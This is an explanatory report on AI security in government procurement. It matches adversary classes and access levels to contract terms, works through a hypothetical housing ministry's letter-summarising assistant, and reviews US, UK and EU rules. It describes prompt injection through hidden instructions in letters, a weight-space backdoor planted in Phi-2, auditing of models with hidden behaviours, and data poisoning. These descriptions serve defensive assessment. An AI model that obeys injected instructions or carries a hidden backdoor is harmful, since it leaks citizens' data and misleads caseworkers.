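More access doesn't always give an attacker an advantage. Huang, Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned models on patient-doctor conversations, then tried to work out confidential facts about the whole collection, such as the proportion of female patients. The black-box attack had the model generate conversations and counted how many had the property. The grey-box attack trained comparison models on similar data with known proportions and looked for differences in the words the models used.

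The grey-box attack worked especially well on models trained only to produce the doctor's answers, when the patient's question revealed the property more clearly than the answer did. The simple black-box attack worked very well on models trained to continue either side of the conversation. Keeping the training method secret would have given a hospital some protection with the first kind of model but little with the second.

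Testers don't always benefit from white-box access either. *AuditBench* (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, using AI agents as the investigators. Black-box tools that guided the agents performed best overall, while white-box tools helped with some models. The raw readings from inside a model were too long and noisy for the agents to use until the researchers filtered them in several stages. Agents also sometimes failed to use relevant evidence they already had. A buyer that pays for white-box access therefore needs testers with suitable tools and practice in using them.

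### Proposals for grading testers' access

Developers have mostly decided for themselves how much access to give outside testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that this access is often limited to black-box queries. It proposes black-, grey- and white-box grades, each including the one before, and a separate "outside-the-box" category for source code, training data and the developer's own test results. The outside-the-box category would have helped most with the secret loyalty, because questioning never found it without the politician's name.

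Charnock and colleagues go into more detail. Their three access levels combine access to the model with information and time.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to a version without safety training; a view of the model's written reasoning; safety filters that testers can switch off | Standing instructions, topics covered in training, list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
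| AL2 | AL1 plus token probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning and the filters' responses | AL1 plus tool settings and a detailed account of the developer's testing methods | At least 20 business days | Models with much greater capabilities |
| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to the model's internal calculations and to the filters | AL2 plus a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Decisions that depend on the test result |

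A tester at AL1 can switch off the filters, which an ordinary black-box attacker can't do. The tester also gets more time than usual. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They match their access levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but admit that the code can be read in other ways.

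The scheme is designed for testing whether a new model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. A ministry, however, buys a complete system that runs from a post room to a database. The lowest level, AL1, assumes the tester can send queries, so the scheme doesn't cover testers who can only send letters, which is all the access some of the ministry's most likely attackers have. Buyers can use the scheme's levels and add a letters-only level below them.

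### The matching procedure

A threat-based access assessment identifies which access levels each adversary class could reach in a particular deployment and sets requirements accordingly. It has five steps.

1. **List the assets.** These are the things an attacker might steal, corrupt or put out of action. The buyer should record where each one is, including copies in logs and backups.
2. **Choose the adversary classes.** Each combines a level of resources, such as OC3, with a position.
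3. **Record the access each class has at the start and could reach.** The contract and system design show the starting point. What the class could reach depends on its money, skill and time, so this is the part where the buyer is most likely to need expert help.
4. **Name what stands in the way.** A useful barrier is something a tester can check, such as a permission setting or a rule that two people must approve a change. An instruction telling the model to ignore suspicious requests is a weak one, because the attacker may be able to override it with another instruction.
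5. **Derive the contract term.** The supplier should have to keep the barrier in place and let a tester try to get past it with the access that the adversary could reach. If no affordable barrier exists, the buyer should change the design, for example by disconnecting the data.

Each barrier should match a particular route of attack. When Huang and colleagues at the University of Southampton raised their chosen set of controls to full strength, their framework's overall risk index fell from 198 to 184 for KServe and from 324 to 266 for another project, Cassava Example. The score for the worst attack did not change, because the controls that would have stopped it were outside the set. A supplier could likewise greatly improve its average security and still leave open the one route that matters to the buyer.

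### A worked example: the ministry's assistant

A hypothetical housing ministry receives thousands of letters a week from tenants and landlords. Its new AI assistant summarises each letter for a caseworker and looks up the sender's history in a database. A developer hosts the model on its own servers. An integrator connects the model to the database, which stays with the ministry. The main assets are the case files, the accuracy of the summaries and the ministry's ability to keep processing letters.

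| Adversary class | Access at the start | Access it could reach | What stands in the way | Contract term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-writer acting alone (OC1) | Planting text | Through the assistant, any database search it is able to run | Software outside the model that limits each search to the sender's own case | Testers send letters containing hidden instructions; the integrator must enforce the limit outside the model |
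| Hostile caseworker (insider) | Sending queries | Other people's files, if the assistant has wider permissions than the caseworker | The assistant searches with the caseworker's own permissions; the ministry keeps a log | Testers get an ordinary caseworker account; the integrator must supply complete logs |
| Criminal group (OC3) | Planting text | Sending queries with a stolen password; copies of letters held by the integrator | A second login check; prompt deletion of copies | Testers start with a stolen password; the integrator must delete copies within an agreed time |
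| Hostile engineer at the integrator (insider) | Sending queries; changing standing instructions and connected tools | Fine-tuning through the developer's interface | A second person approves every change | Testers see the full configuration; the integrator must record who made and approved each change |
| Foreign state working through the developer (OC4) | None, unless it already has a helper inside | Reading queries; reading and altering weights | The developer's internal security, which the ministry can't inspect | An independent tester examines that security and the weights on the developer's premises; the developer must not keep queries |
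| Someone who poisons public data (OC2) | Altering training data | Planting text in letters that trigger a backdoor | The developer's checks on its data | The developer must describe its sources and checks; testers may read all data used for fine-tuning |

The letter-writer has the least money and access but may be the most urgent problem. Suppose a landlord sends a letter with a hidden instruction to look up a tenant's new address. If the assistant is allowed to search the whole database, it might put the address in its summary, which the caseworker would see but the landlord wouldn't. The more immediate danger at this stage is a false summary, which could lead the caseworker to believe, for example, that a tenant has withdrawn a complaint.

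Suppose that six months later the integrator adds a feature that drafts replies. The tenant's address could end up in a letter to the landlord if a caseworker signs the draft without checking it. The landlord's access level and the model haven't changed, but a mistake that would have been harmless in an internal note now leaks the address. The ministry should repeat the assessment whenever someone connects a new tool or gives the assistant a new way to send information out.

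Integrators commonly make the mistake of giving the assistant one powerful database account because this is easier than checking each user's permissions. A hostile caseworker who can open files from only one district could then ask the assistant about the whole country. Testing the model's answers might not reveal this, but a tester would find it by logging in with an ordinary account and asking a few questions about another district.

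The integrator may also offer to fine-tune the model on old case files so that it learns the ministry's style. The access permissions on those files would not carry over to the model. Villa and colleagues argue that hiding training data from users conflicts with making the model useful. They recommend removing private data before training or restricting the trained model to people entitled to see that data. The ministry could instead provide invented letters in the right style, or do without fine-tuning.

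The row for the foreign state is the hardest to fill in. The ministry can't check the developer's defences itself, and an OC4 attacker might get past them even if they are good. A promise not to store queries helps, but it doesn't protect them from someone who can read them as they arrive. If this attacker is a realistic concern, the ministry may need to run the model somewhere else.

### Supplier-hosted or on the ministry's own servers

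The ministry could instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. Then neither the developer nor a government with power over the developer could see the letters or replace the model remotely, unless that government also broke into the ministry. Testers could examine the weights without asking anyone's permission, which removes the trade-secret objection. They still might not get the training data, because many developers release the weights but not the data.

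However, every attacker can examine the weights too. The developer of a hosted model can limit queries and look for signs that someone is probing it. With an open-weight model, the hostile landlord can test letters at home on an identical copy and post only the one that works best. That letter might still fail at the ministry, because the landlord doesn't know the ministry's standing instructions. But the buyer should assume that even an OC1 attacker has had unlimited practice against the model, and test accordingly.

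The download itself needs protection. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, in under six minutes by changing about 5,600 of its 2.78 billion weights (0.0002 per cent). On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position checked, so a quick comparison of answers would probably have missed the change. Comparing the weights with a trusted original revealed a large anomaly.

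Backdoors are harder to detect when the buyer has no trusted original for comparison. Tanveer's scanner, which can work without one, correctly labelled four of five backdoored files, but it labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean files. A ministry that rejected every suspicious file would have no model to use, and if it accepted them it would let in a backdoor. The usual check is a checksum, a short code calculated from a file, which shows whether the file matches the one its publisher meant to release but can't show whether that version is safe.

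Phi-2 is an old model, and the backdoor only made it print a short marker. Li and colleagues found that some weight-editing attacks that worked on earlier models had much less effect on modern open-weight ones. This makes a hidden backdoor in a well-known current model less likely than Tanveer's result alone might suggest. The ministry should still get the weights from the original developer rather than download a modified copy from a stranger, confirm the checksum through a separate channel, and limit who can replace the file afterwards.

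That last job shifts much of the responsibility for security to the ministry. Its administrators can now alter the weights, so the table should list them as insiders, and its servers have to withstand attackers that a large cloud company might be better equipped to stop. As a middle course, a developer's closed model can run on the government's own systems, as Claude did for the Pentagon. This can keep queries away from the developer and prevent remote changes without publishing the weights, though the ministry's testers will again have to negotiate access to the weights.

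For this ministry, I would choose its own servers only if it feared the developer's access more than its own administrators' mistakes.

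## What United States federal rules say about threats and access

None of the main federal texts on buying AI names adversaries, grades the access each could get and sets requirements to match. Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 comes closest. In it, Congress told the Pentagon to give the strongest protection to the systems that attackers would most like to reach, but didn't describe the attackers. The GSA clause, which officials can already put into contracts, mainly concerns the government's data and who controls the model.

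### The general memo on buying AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, issued memorandum M-25-22 in April 2025 as general guidance on buying AI. As Lugo and Davis describe it, the memo supports contract terms for testing and monitoring a system after award. It also recommends that agencies test with data they control and that resembles real use. Agencies can use the memo to ask for independent evaluation, the ability to return to an earlier version, and performance standards that each new version must meet before it is deployed.

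An agency that keeps its test data private makes cheating harder, because the supplier can't tune the model to questions it has never seen. But these terms cover only performance, and a model with a backdoor could meet every performance standard. According to Lugo and Davis, the memo doesn't list attackers or set out a scale of access.

Its predecessor, M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB, 2024), sorted AI by its possible harm to the public and required extra safeguards for systems that could affect people's rights or safety. The memo exempted the intelligence agencies and any AI bought as part of a national security system, which roughly means one used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. It also exempted common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors.

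The word-processor exemption is hard to defend on security grounds, because an instruction hidden in a document can reach a word processor's AI assistant as easily as an assistant built specially for the agency. The GSA clause now expressly covers assistants built into such software.

A later OMB memo, M-26-04, adds "unbiased AI" terms about factual accuracy and political neutrality, which are not security terms.

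### Guidance for Pentagon software programmes

The Pentagon has much more guidance, which Lugo and Davis tested on two hypothetical programmes in their June 2026 study. The first, "Targeting AI", combines camera images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator, and has to run near the front line with unreliable communications. The second is a flight planner that works out fuel-saving routes from aircraft data, weather and airspace restrictions.

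In the planning phase of the software acquisition pathway, a team writes its strategies for buying, testing, securing and supporting the product. The researchers rated the guidance on five concerns. Guidance was "explicit" if it contained a direct order, an assigned role, a trigger for a decision or a specific content requirement. It was "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if the team would have to invent its own answer.

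| Concern | Rating for Targeting AI | What the guidance provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Partial | Protection against theft; early planning for data rights | Rules on recording data's origin, checking labels and tracking versions |
| Testing | Explicit | Specific advice from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office | The core instructions don't contain this advice, so a team may overlook it |
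| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | Continuous security testing and supply-chain checks | A record linking each release to its data, weights and settings |
| Support after delivery | Partial | Monitoring, control of updates and a way back to an earlier version | Thresholds for detecting drift, retraining and seeking fresh approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | Ethical principles and rules on accountability | A required oversight plan or review before development starts |

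The existing guidance was generally good enough for the flight planner, whose team could rely on ordinary tests and version records. This makes it less likely that the gaps arose simply because Pentagon guidance is vague about everything.

The missing release record matters most when a team is trying to work out who attacked its system. Suppose Targeting AI starts marking ambulances as targets. Lugo and Davis warn that the team might be unable to tell whether someone exploited the code, poisoned the data, tampered with the model or supplied a bad component. Each explanation suggests an attacker with different access, so without the record the team can't tell which access to restrict. If the data was poisoned, the team should look at whoever could influence the sensors. If someone replaced the weights, it should look at the server and the people who can log in to it.

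The data guidance has a similar weakness. It would help the team stop a spy from copying the training images, but it would help less against a clerk who mislabels them.

Lugo and Davis did not ask whether the guidance tells teams which attackers to expect. The closest requirement they mention is in a Pentagon cybersecurity instruction, under which programme managers must identify and document the consequences of a breach. A team could start a threat-based access assessment from that record, because it would at least know what it was protecting.

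The specific gaps are better evidence than the ratings because any reader can check them, for example by looking at whether the instructions require a record linking data to weights. One author, who has worked in defence acquisition, assigned all the ratings, and nobody repeated the exercise independently. Another reader might have lowered the rating for testing guidance to partial, since it depends on supplementary advice, or raised the rating for support after delivery, where the study counted the rules on monitoring and updates as explicit, largely because of M-25-22.

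The researchers propose a separate branch for AI programmes within the software pathway. Its standard documents would include an annex on training and test data, triggers for retraining or new approval, and a record of what went into each release. They argue that otherwise "the government must already know to ask" for these things, and a team that doesn't know will tend to accept whatever the contractor proposes. They also warn that their findings may apply less well to simpler purchases, such as an office chatbot. They gathered their documents in November 2025, so the study doesn't cover what Congress did the following month.

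### What Congress ordered in December 2025

The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 required the Secretary of Defense to develop and carry out a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems within 180 days.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists the threats that the policy must address, including prompt injection, data leakage, model tampering, model extraction, supply-chain attacks, jailbreaks and model serialization attacks. In a jailbreak, a user gets round a model's refusals. In a serialization attack, someone hides malicious code in a saved model file so that it runs when a computer loads the file.

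The list names types of attack but not who might carry them out. A programme manager learns that the policy has to deal with prompt injection, but not whether to expect a student or an intelligence service with a year to prepare. The list also doesn't grade attacks by the access they require. It puts model tampering, which requires a way to alter the model's weights, alongside prompt injection, which may require only an email address.

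Congress singled out AI suppliers "headquartered in or operating from foreign countries of concern". The Pentagon also had to review its own security practices and report the findings, including the risks from these companies' models. The review had to cover software that staff use without permission, which is sensible because contract terms don't protect classified text that an employee pastes into a foreign chatbot.

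U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI and then to amend the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR, or take similar action, so that contractors must follow the framework. The framework must extend existing Pentagon schemes where feasible, including CMMC, which certifies contractors' cybersecurity. Three passages in the section bear directly on threats and access.

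The first passage requires security to be "proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks" that would follow from the technology "being stolen or tampered with". A tool that drafts canteen menus should therefore face lighter requirements than one that plans air strikes, even if both run on the same model. The passage grades systems by the harm an attack could do, so it helps a buyer identify its assets but doesn't help much with estimating who will attack them.

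Under the second passage, any requirements must be, as far as practicable, "narrowly tailored to the specific covered artificial intelligence and machine learning technologies" that a company handles. They must also differ according to whether the company develops, deploys, stores or hosts those technologies. None of the other texts comes closer to grading access, because a company's role largely determines what its staff can reach. An engineer at a firm that stores weights may be able to copy them, whereas one at a firm that only deploys the model may be able to reach only its standing instructions and connected tools. The passage distinguishes between suppliers' roles but does not cover what an outsider could reach after breaking in.

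The third passage, on threats, requires the framework to give priority to the most capable AI systems, those that might be "of highest interest to cyber threat actors". Officials must judge that interest from risk assessments and threat reporting. The strictest requirements must give these systems protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems".

Here Congress ties requirements to adversaries, but loosely. The passage is headed "Highly capable cyber threat actors", but the text underneath describes the AI systems as highly capable, not the actors. The next paragraph directs the Secretary to protect against the threat actors "described" in that text, which mentions only what might interest them. A criminal group and a foreign intelligence service might both be interested in the same model, so this description does not distinguish between them. The Pentagon could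 fill the gap with RAND's OC scale, for instance by requiring protection against OC4 for certain weights, but the section does not require it to.

The section also covers insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned data and theft. The item on insiders refers to the department's own workforce, so it doesn't clearly cover a hostile engineer at the integrator, whom a contract can do more about. The framework would have to address that engineer under the items on supply chains or tampering.

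Congress also requires the Secretary to weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development and deployment. If the framework's drafters wanted two people to approve every copy of a model's weights, they would need to show that the protection was worth the delay. This would be easier if they had said which attacker the rule was meant to stop.

As written, section 1513 is broader than many procurement rules. It covers any company with "a contract or other agreement", which should include companies with other transaction agreements (OTAs), which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). It also covers weights, training data, source code and the software used to evaluate a model. Whether it affects suppliers in practice depends on the rules the Pentagon writes to implement it.

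The 180-day period in both sections ended on 16 June 2026. By then the Pentagon was supposed to have its section 1512 policy in force and to have sent Congress an update on section 1513. The report on its security practices was due on 31 August. These dates have passed, but outsiders may not know whether the Pentagon met them, because neither section requires it to publish anything and the update and the report go to congressional committees. A bidder should ask the contracting officer whether the policy exists and whether it applies to the purchase.

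Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the new contract rules. Its only deadline is for updating Congress on progress, which the Pentagon could meet even if it had barely started.

The Pentagon has been quicker to give its buyers wording on political neutrality than on security. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 that contains templates for choosing requirements, instructing bidders and writing the contract. The templates implement M-26-04 and let each buyer adjust the wording to the risk. The same format would suit security well. Buyers could choose an adversary class and an access level on a form that supplied the matching contract term, which would save many officers from writing their own.

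### NIST's control overlays

Section 1513 also directs the Pentagon to draw on NIST's security publications. The best known is Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal systems. A control might require an agency to limit each user to the permissions they need or to keep a log of changes. Agencies start from a low, moderate or high baseline of controls, depending on how much harm a breach would do. An overlay then adds, removes or adjusts controls for a particular kind of system.

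In August 2025 NIST proposed separate AI overlays for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the developers who build models. Dividing the overlays by use makes sense for the people who run the systems, because an agent that can send payments needs controls that a demand forecaster doesn't.

For the housing ministry's assistant, an overlay could turn a general rule on permissions into a precise one, such as requiring the assistant to search with the caseworker's own account. This would limit what a hostile caseworker or landlord could reach. But this approach starts from the harm a breach would cause and the type of system, so the ministry would still have to work out for itself whether to expect an amateur or a foreign state. That determines how hard testers should try to break the control.

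### How the GSA clause took shape

GSA showed the first version of its clause to industry in March 2026 as part of a planned update to its schedule contracts. The draft is dated February, and the law firm Alston & Bird dates it to January. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contracting officers to insert the clause in every solicitation and contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities".

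The March draft also banned foreign AI. GSA took its definition of American AI from M-25-22. The law firm Jenner & Block quotes the ban as extending to any component "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities", and reads it as covering open-source components of foreign origin. Under this wording, a contractor could have broken its contract by using a small open-source component from a Canadian programmer, because the ban treated that component as the same risk as one from a Chinese state laboratory.

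After industry objected, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and delayed the clause. It published a revised draft on 17 June, with comments due by 3 August. GSA explained in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) that the subject was complex and that it wanted feedback before choosing between a deviation and formal rulemaking. The new draft was about protecting data in large language models, not AI in general. According to Alston & Bird, the contracts GSA meant it for include the schedules and OASIS+, a governmentwide contract for services.

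The June draft dropped the ban. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes its replacement, a duty to use models under US control as much as possible. According to Letson and colleagues, the draft's treatment of foreign control refers to the Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In PSC (2026), the Professional Services Council, a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the change as a move towards risk-based screening.

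Alston & Bird report that GSA also asked commenters about foreign governments that could get a supplier to secretly alter a model. This question covered both an adversary and an access level, and was the closest the drafting came to a threat-based access assessment. It is a better question than where a company has its headquarters, because a buyer can act on the answer, for example by running the model on its own servers and refusing any update it hasn't tested.

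GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Palantir wanted it to withdraw the rule altogether. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports complaints that the rule could exclude open-source AI. PSC argued that contractors couldn't realistically impose the clause on the developers of open-weight models. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models, wrote that duties should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

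The law firm Covington dates the announcement of the final text to 28 September. GSA issued it as a class deviation in memo RGO-2026-01. According to Will, contracting officers could use the clause before it took effect on 19 October and may add it to existing contracts at their discretion. GSA planned to add it to the schedule contracts in an update on 6 November.

### What the clause covers

The final clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, AI agent, document tool or similar product in which a large language model is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause is not part of the contract if only the contractor's internal systems use the model. It therefore generally does not cover a consultant who uses a chatbot to edit an invoice. It also generally does not cover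 a power-forecasting system or image classifier that contains no language model, although data poisoning can ruin either one.

The clause has terms on testing, incidents, updates and subcontractors. For a security buyer, its most interesting idea is a new category of protected information called "Government Usage Context". This covers records that exist because the government used the model and that, alone or in combination, reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities or priorities.

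The definition resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed at a GSA listening session in July. According to Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, she asked whether information is tied to government use, whether it shows how the government operates, and whether someone could infer this even if no single record reveals it. If officials at a ministry ask its assistant 400 questions about one landlord in a week, each question may reveal little, but someone reading the log could tell that an investigation is under way. A clause that protected only confidential documents might not cover the log.

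The clause also allows hosts, maintenance firms and technical support staff to see government data "only to the extent necessary" for the contract. This limits access, but the only test is necessity, so an engineer who needs to read one log entry and an engineer who needs to copy the whole database both meet it. The buyer has to set finer limits, such as a time limit on the account or a requirement for a second person's approval.

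If an American agency bought the housing ministry's assistant through GSA, the clause would protect the letters, the summaries and probably the logs. The terms that Wiley and Will describe do not require the system to withstand the landlord who hides an instruction in a letter, so the contracting officer would have to add that requirement to the order. The clause is about data, and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, fairly described the final terms as "a stronger foundation for safeguarding government data".

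### Foreign control and open models

The final clause still sets requirements for the origin, ownership, jurisdiction or foreign control of models, but it treats three kinds of open product differently.

- A **fully open model** has its design, weights, training code and datasets available for anyone to inspect.
- An **open-weight model** has public weights, but its training code and data are not public.
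- An **open-LLM component** is free, open-source software that anyone may study, change and pass on.

A contractor does not have to pass the foreign-control terms on to suppliers of fully open models or open-LLM components, but it may still have to satisfy those terms itself. The exception does not cover open-weight models. Bidders should also check the criteria in the final text before relying on the June draft's list of adversary governments.

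Security is a good reason to treat fully open models differently from open-weight ones. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, reading the training data worked better than questioning the model. A buyer suspicious of a foreign developer can inspect the training data if the developer publishes it, but has much less evidence to examine if only the weights are available.

The argument is weaker when the dataset contains trillions of words, because public data is useful only if someone reads it, and the agency probably won't. The agency also has to trust that the published data is what the developer used. Retraining the model to check would cost far more than most agencies would spend on a chatbot.

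The exception also depends on what the developer publishes rather than on the access it keeps. A foreign company that hosts a fully open model can read the agency's queries as they arrive. One that has published an open-weight model can't see or change the copy on the agency's own servers, although it may have tampered with the model before release. The first company has much more access, yet its model is in the favoured category. The clause's data rules may restrain an honest host, but they would do little to stop one acting on its government's orders.

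Leaving out open-weight models may matter less than their developers feared. GSA narrowed the clause so that contractors pass it on only to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer that publishes a model's weights online and never sees the agency's data doesn't seem to be a subcontractor under that definition, but a company that hosts the model for the contractor does. This is close to what Nvidia asked for, and it puts the burden on a company that can read the data.

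### The answers side by side

| Text | Who has to act on it | Does it name adversaries? | Does it grade access? | Does it tie requirements to either? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Federal agencies | None in Lugo and Davis's account | No scale in that account | No; its terms are mostly about performance and updates |
| Pentagon software pathway guidance | Pentagon programme teams | Lugo and Davis did not examine this | Lugo and Davis did not examine this | Teams must check the supply chain and document the consequences of a breach |
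| Section 1512 | The Pentagon | It lists attacks, and singles out companies in foreign countries of concern | No | No; the Pentagon's policy could do so |
| Section 1513 | The Pentagon, then its suppliers | "Cyber threat actors", without a description, and insiders in the department's workforce | Partly, by the supplier's task | Yes, loosely; the strictest rules go to the systems attackers most want |
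| NIST's proposed AI overlays | Agencies and developers that use them | No; they divide systems by use | No scale, though individual controls limit access | They follow the type of system and the harm from a breach |
| GSA clause | Suppliers on GSA contracts | Only through its rules on foreign control | Service providers may see only the data they need | Foreign-control terms depend on ownership and openness, not on what the supplier can reach |

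## What British, European, Australian and local-government guidance says

British and European guidance goes further than most US federal texts by telling organisations to analyse the threats to each AI system and to repeat the analysis when the system changes. But most of it is voluntary. It usually describes attacks but not attackers, and the main exception is a risk assessment that Ireland's cyber security agency published in June 2026.

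### The British Code and the European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles covering an AI system's life from design to disposal. The government intended it as the basis for an international standard. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published its version, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a European standard, EN 304 223, in December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

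The ETSI standard is now a better text to cite in a contract than the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). Their provisions are almost word for word the same, but ETSI also has a companion document on assessing whether a system meets them, which the two sides can use to settle disputes. Officials promised on the Code's web page to update the Code to match the standard, but as of May 2026 the page recorded no update.

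Neither text binds a supplier unless the buyer makes compliance a term of the contract. The Code defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code", so a company does not break the law by ignoring it.

Both texts require developers and "system operators" to analyse threats and manage the risks. A system operator is any organisation that deploys a model in its own systems or for a customer, so the term covers both the housing ministry and the integrator of its assistant. Developers and operators must repeat the analysis whenever someone adds or changes a setting. The integrator would have to reassess what a hostile landlord could do if it let the assistant draft replies, for example. A developer that finds a threat it can't remove must tell the operators, who must tell the users.

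The provision on threat modelling gives three examples of attacks: data poisoning, model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). It leaves out prompt injection, although the introductions to both texts mention it. An integrator that considered only these three examples would miss the threat from the landlord.

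A paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre offers a longer checklist. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, the paper matches seven classes of attack, including attacks on hardware, with eight goals, such as extracting data or embedding hidden behaviour. The checklist would help the integrator notice what it had forgotten, but it doesn't cover how capable the attackers are.

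The standard does imply that developers have to treat their own customers as possible attackers. Developers that offer an API must protect it, for example by limiting how fast customers can send queries. They should also check that a model's answers don't help operators or users reverse-engineer it or gain unintended influence over the system. To guard against the supplier itself, the buyer has to rely mainly on due diligence, which may show whether a company is careful but not what one of its engineers could do on a foreign government's orders.

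An AI system may have only the permissions it needs to work, and someone has to assess the risk of granting them. There is no scale of access, but this rule would at least stop the integrator from giving the assistant one powerful database account to save time.

The rules on suppliers require operators to rerun evaluations on any released model they plan to use, even if the developer has already tested it. If operators choose a poorly documented or poorly secured model, they must justify the choice in writing and add controls to reduce the risk. They may cite the lack of any other supplier as justification.

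Developers must publish checksums for the model components they share. They must also document where public training data came from, and should at least record each web address and the date they collected the page. If someone later reports that an attacker bought one of those addresses, the developer can check whether it collected the page before or after the sale.

Companies that sell models without developing or deploying them are unlikely to be within the Code's scope. If the ministry buys from such a reseller, the reseller's promise to follow the Code may be worth very little.

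### What the standard requires and what it only recommends

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. If a contract demands only compliance with the standard, the supplier has to meet the requirements but not the recommendations.

| Obligation | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers test before release; operators test before deployment, with the developers' support | Independent testers with relevant skills; developers share their findings with operators |
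| Logging | Operators log what the system and its users do | Operators analyse the logs for breaches, anomalies and gradual changes |
| Incidents | Developers and operators write, test and maintain plans for handling incidents and recovering from them | They help users during and after an incident, under a process agreed in the contract |
| Updates | Developers provide security updates where possible and notify operators; operators tell users before updating a model | Developers repeat security testing after a major update and let operators try the new version first |

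A supplier could meet every requirement in the table even if it tested its own model, kept the findings to itself and collected logs that nobody read. A buyer that wants more should change "should" to "shall" in the recommendations it cares about and put them in the contract.

Even then, the standard sets no deadline for telling a customer about an incident, and it doesn't define a "major" update. A developer could replace a model's weights and call the change minor, and the buyer couldn't use the standard to prove otherwise.

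Suppliers may accept the basic requirements fairly readily. In the UK government's 2024 consultation, 80 per cent of respondents endorsed its plan for a voluntary code and a global standard. This is weak evidence of what suppliers would sign, because a company can support a voluntary code and still refuse the same wording in a contract with penalties.

### The Ministry of Defence

British defence buyers have a stricter text, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936). It is a directive to the ministry's own staff, who have to comply wherever it says "must". Suppliers have to follow it only as far as their contracts require. The public version is V1.1, dated November 2024. The ministry committed to reviewing the directive at least every two years, so bidders should ask whether a replacement is planned.

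A cover note softens the directive by describing it as "the aiming point or ideal end state" while the supporting tools are still being developed. Teams that can't comply yet should understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

JSP 936 expressly requires teams to consider in their security analysis how an adversary might interfere with the AI's performance, for example by poisoning its data or giving it a misleading input. Teams must also know how the system will behave outside its "operational design domain", the conditions in which they have shown that it works. For example, they have to consider beforehand whether an image classifier should shut down safely or carry on working if an enemy covers its vehicles with a pattern the classifier has never seen.

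The directive doesn't say who these adversaries are or what they can do. The ministry removed direct references to its internal policies before publication, so there may be more detail in documents that outsiders can't read.

Its nearest equivalent to graded access is the existing security classification system. A model developed with classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data, and teams must consider a higher classification because a collection of facts can reveal more than each fact alone. The same rule would suit the housing ministry if it fine-tuned its assistant on case files.

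Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design Requirements* (2023), the official sponsoring a new capability must document who will operate it, how people will access, store and process its data, and what part suppliers will play. A team doing a threat-based access assessment could use that record to work out each group's initial access, but would still have to estimate what an attacker could reach from there.

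JSP 936 requires teams to test a model at the edges of its operating conditions as well as in normal use. They must keep separate data for a verification team, so that the developers don't assess their own work. After an update, testers must check old behaviours as well as new ones, because a model can lose one ability while learning another. Teams must monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", which could mean hourly or yearly. The chapters on security and suppliers set no deadline for a supplier to report an incident.

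Buyers must also require suppliers to show that they are competent to deliver a product reliable enough for its purpose. Suppliers that use third-party software, including open-source tools, must explain why it doesn't undermine confidence in the finished system. The origin of all training and test data must be recorded, partly to make sure no adversary has planted a vulnerability in it.

These duties have not yet become standard contract terms. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, explains that the ministry's standard conditions on intellectual property and technical data were designed for patents, designs and technical documents, not training data or model weights. The brief recommends new clauses that distinguish routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data for the same task,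 from material changes, such as a new model design or a new use. It also recommends that suppliers disclose the models and components they depend on and the countries where the computing takes place. Knowing the countries would help a buyer identify governments that could put pressure on the supplier.

In April 2026 the ministry opened a three-month route for buying software and AI. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. Standard clauses matter more at the faster pace, because a team with three months is unlikely to write good security terms from scratch.

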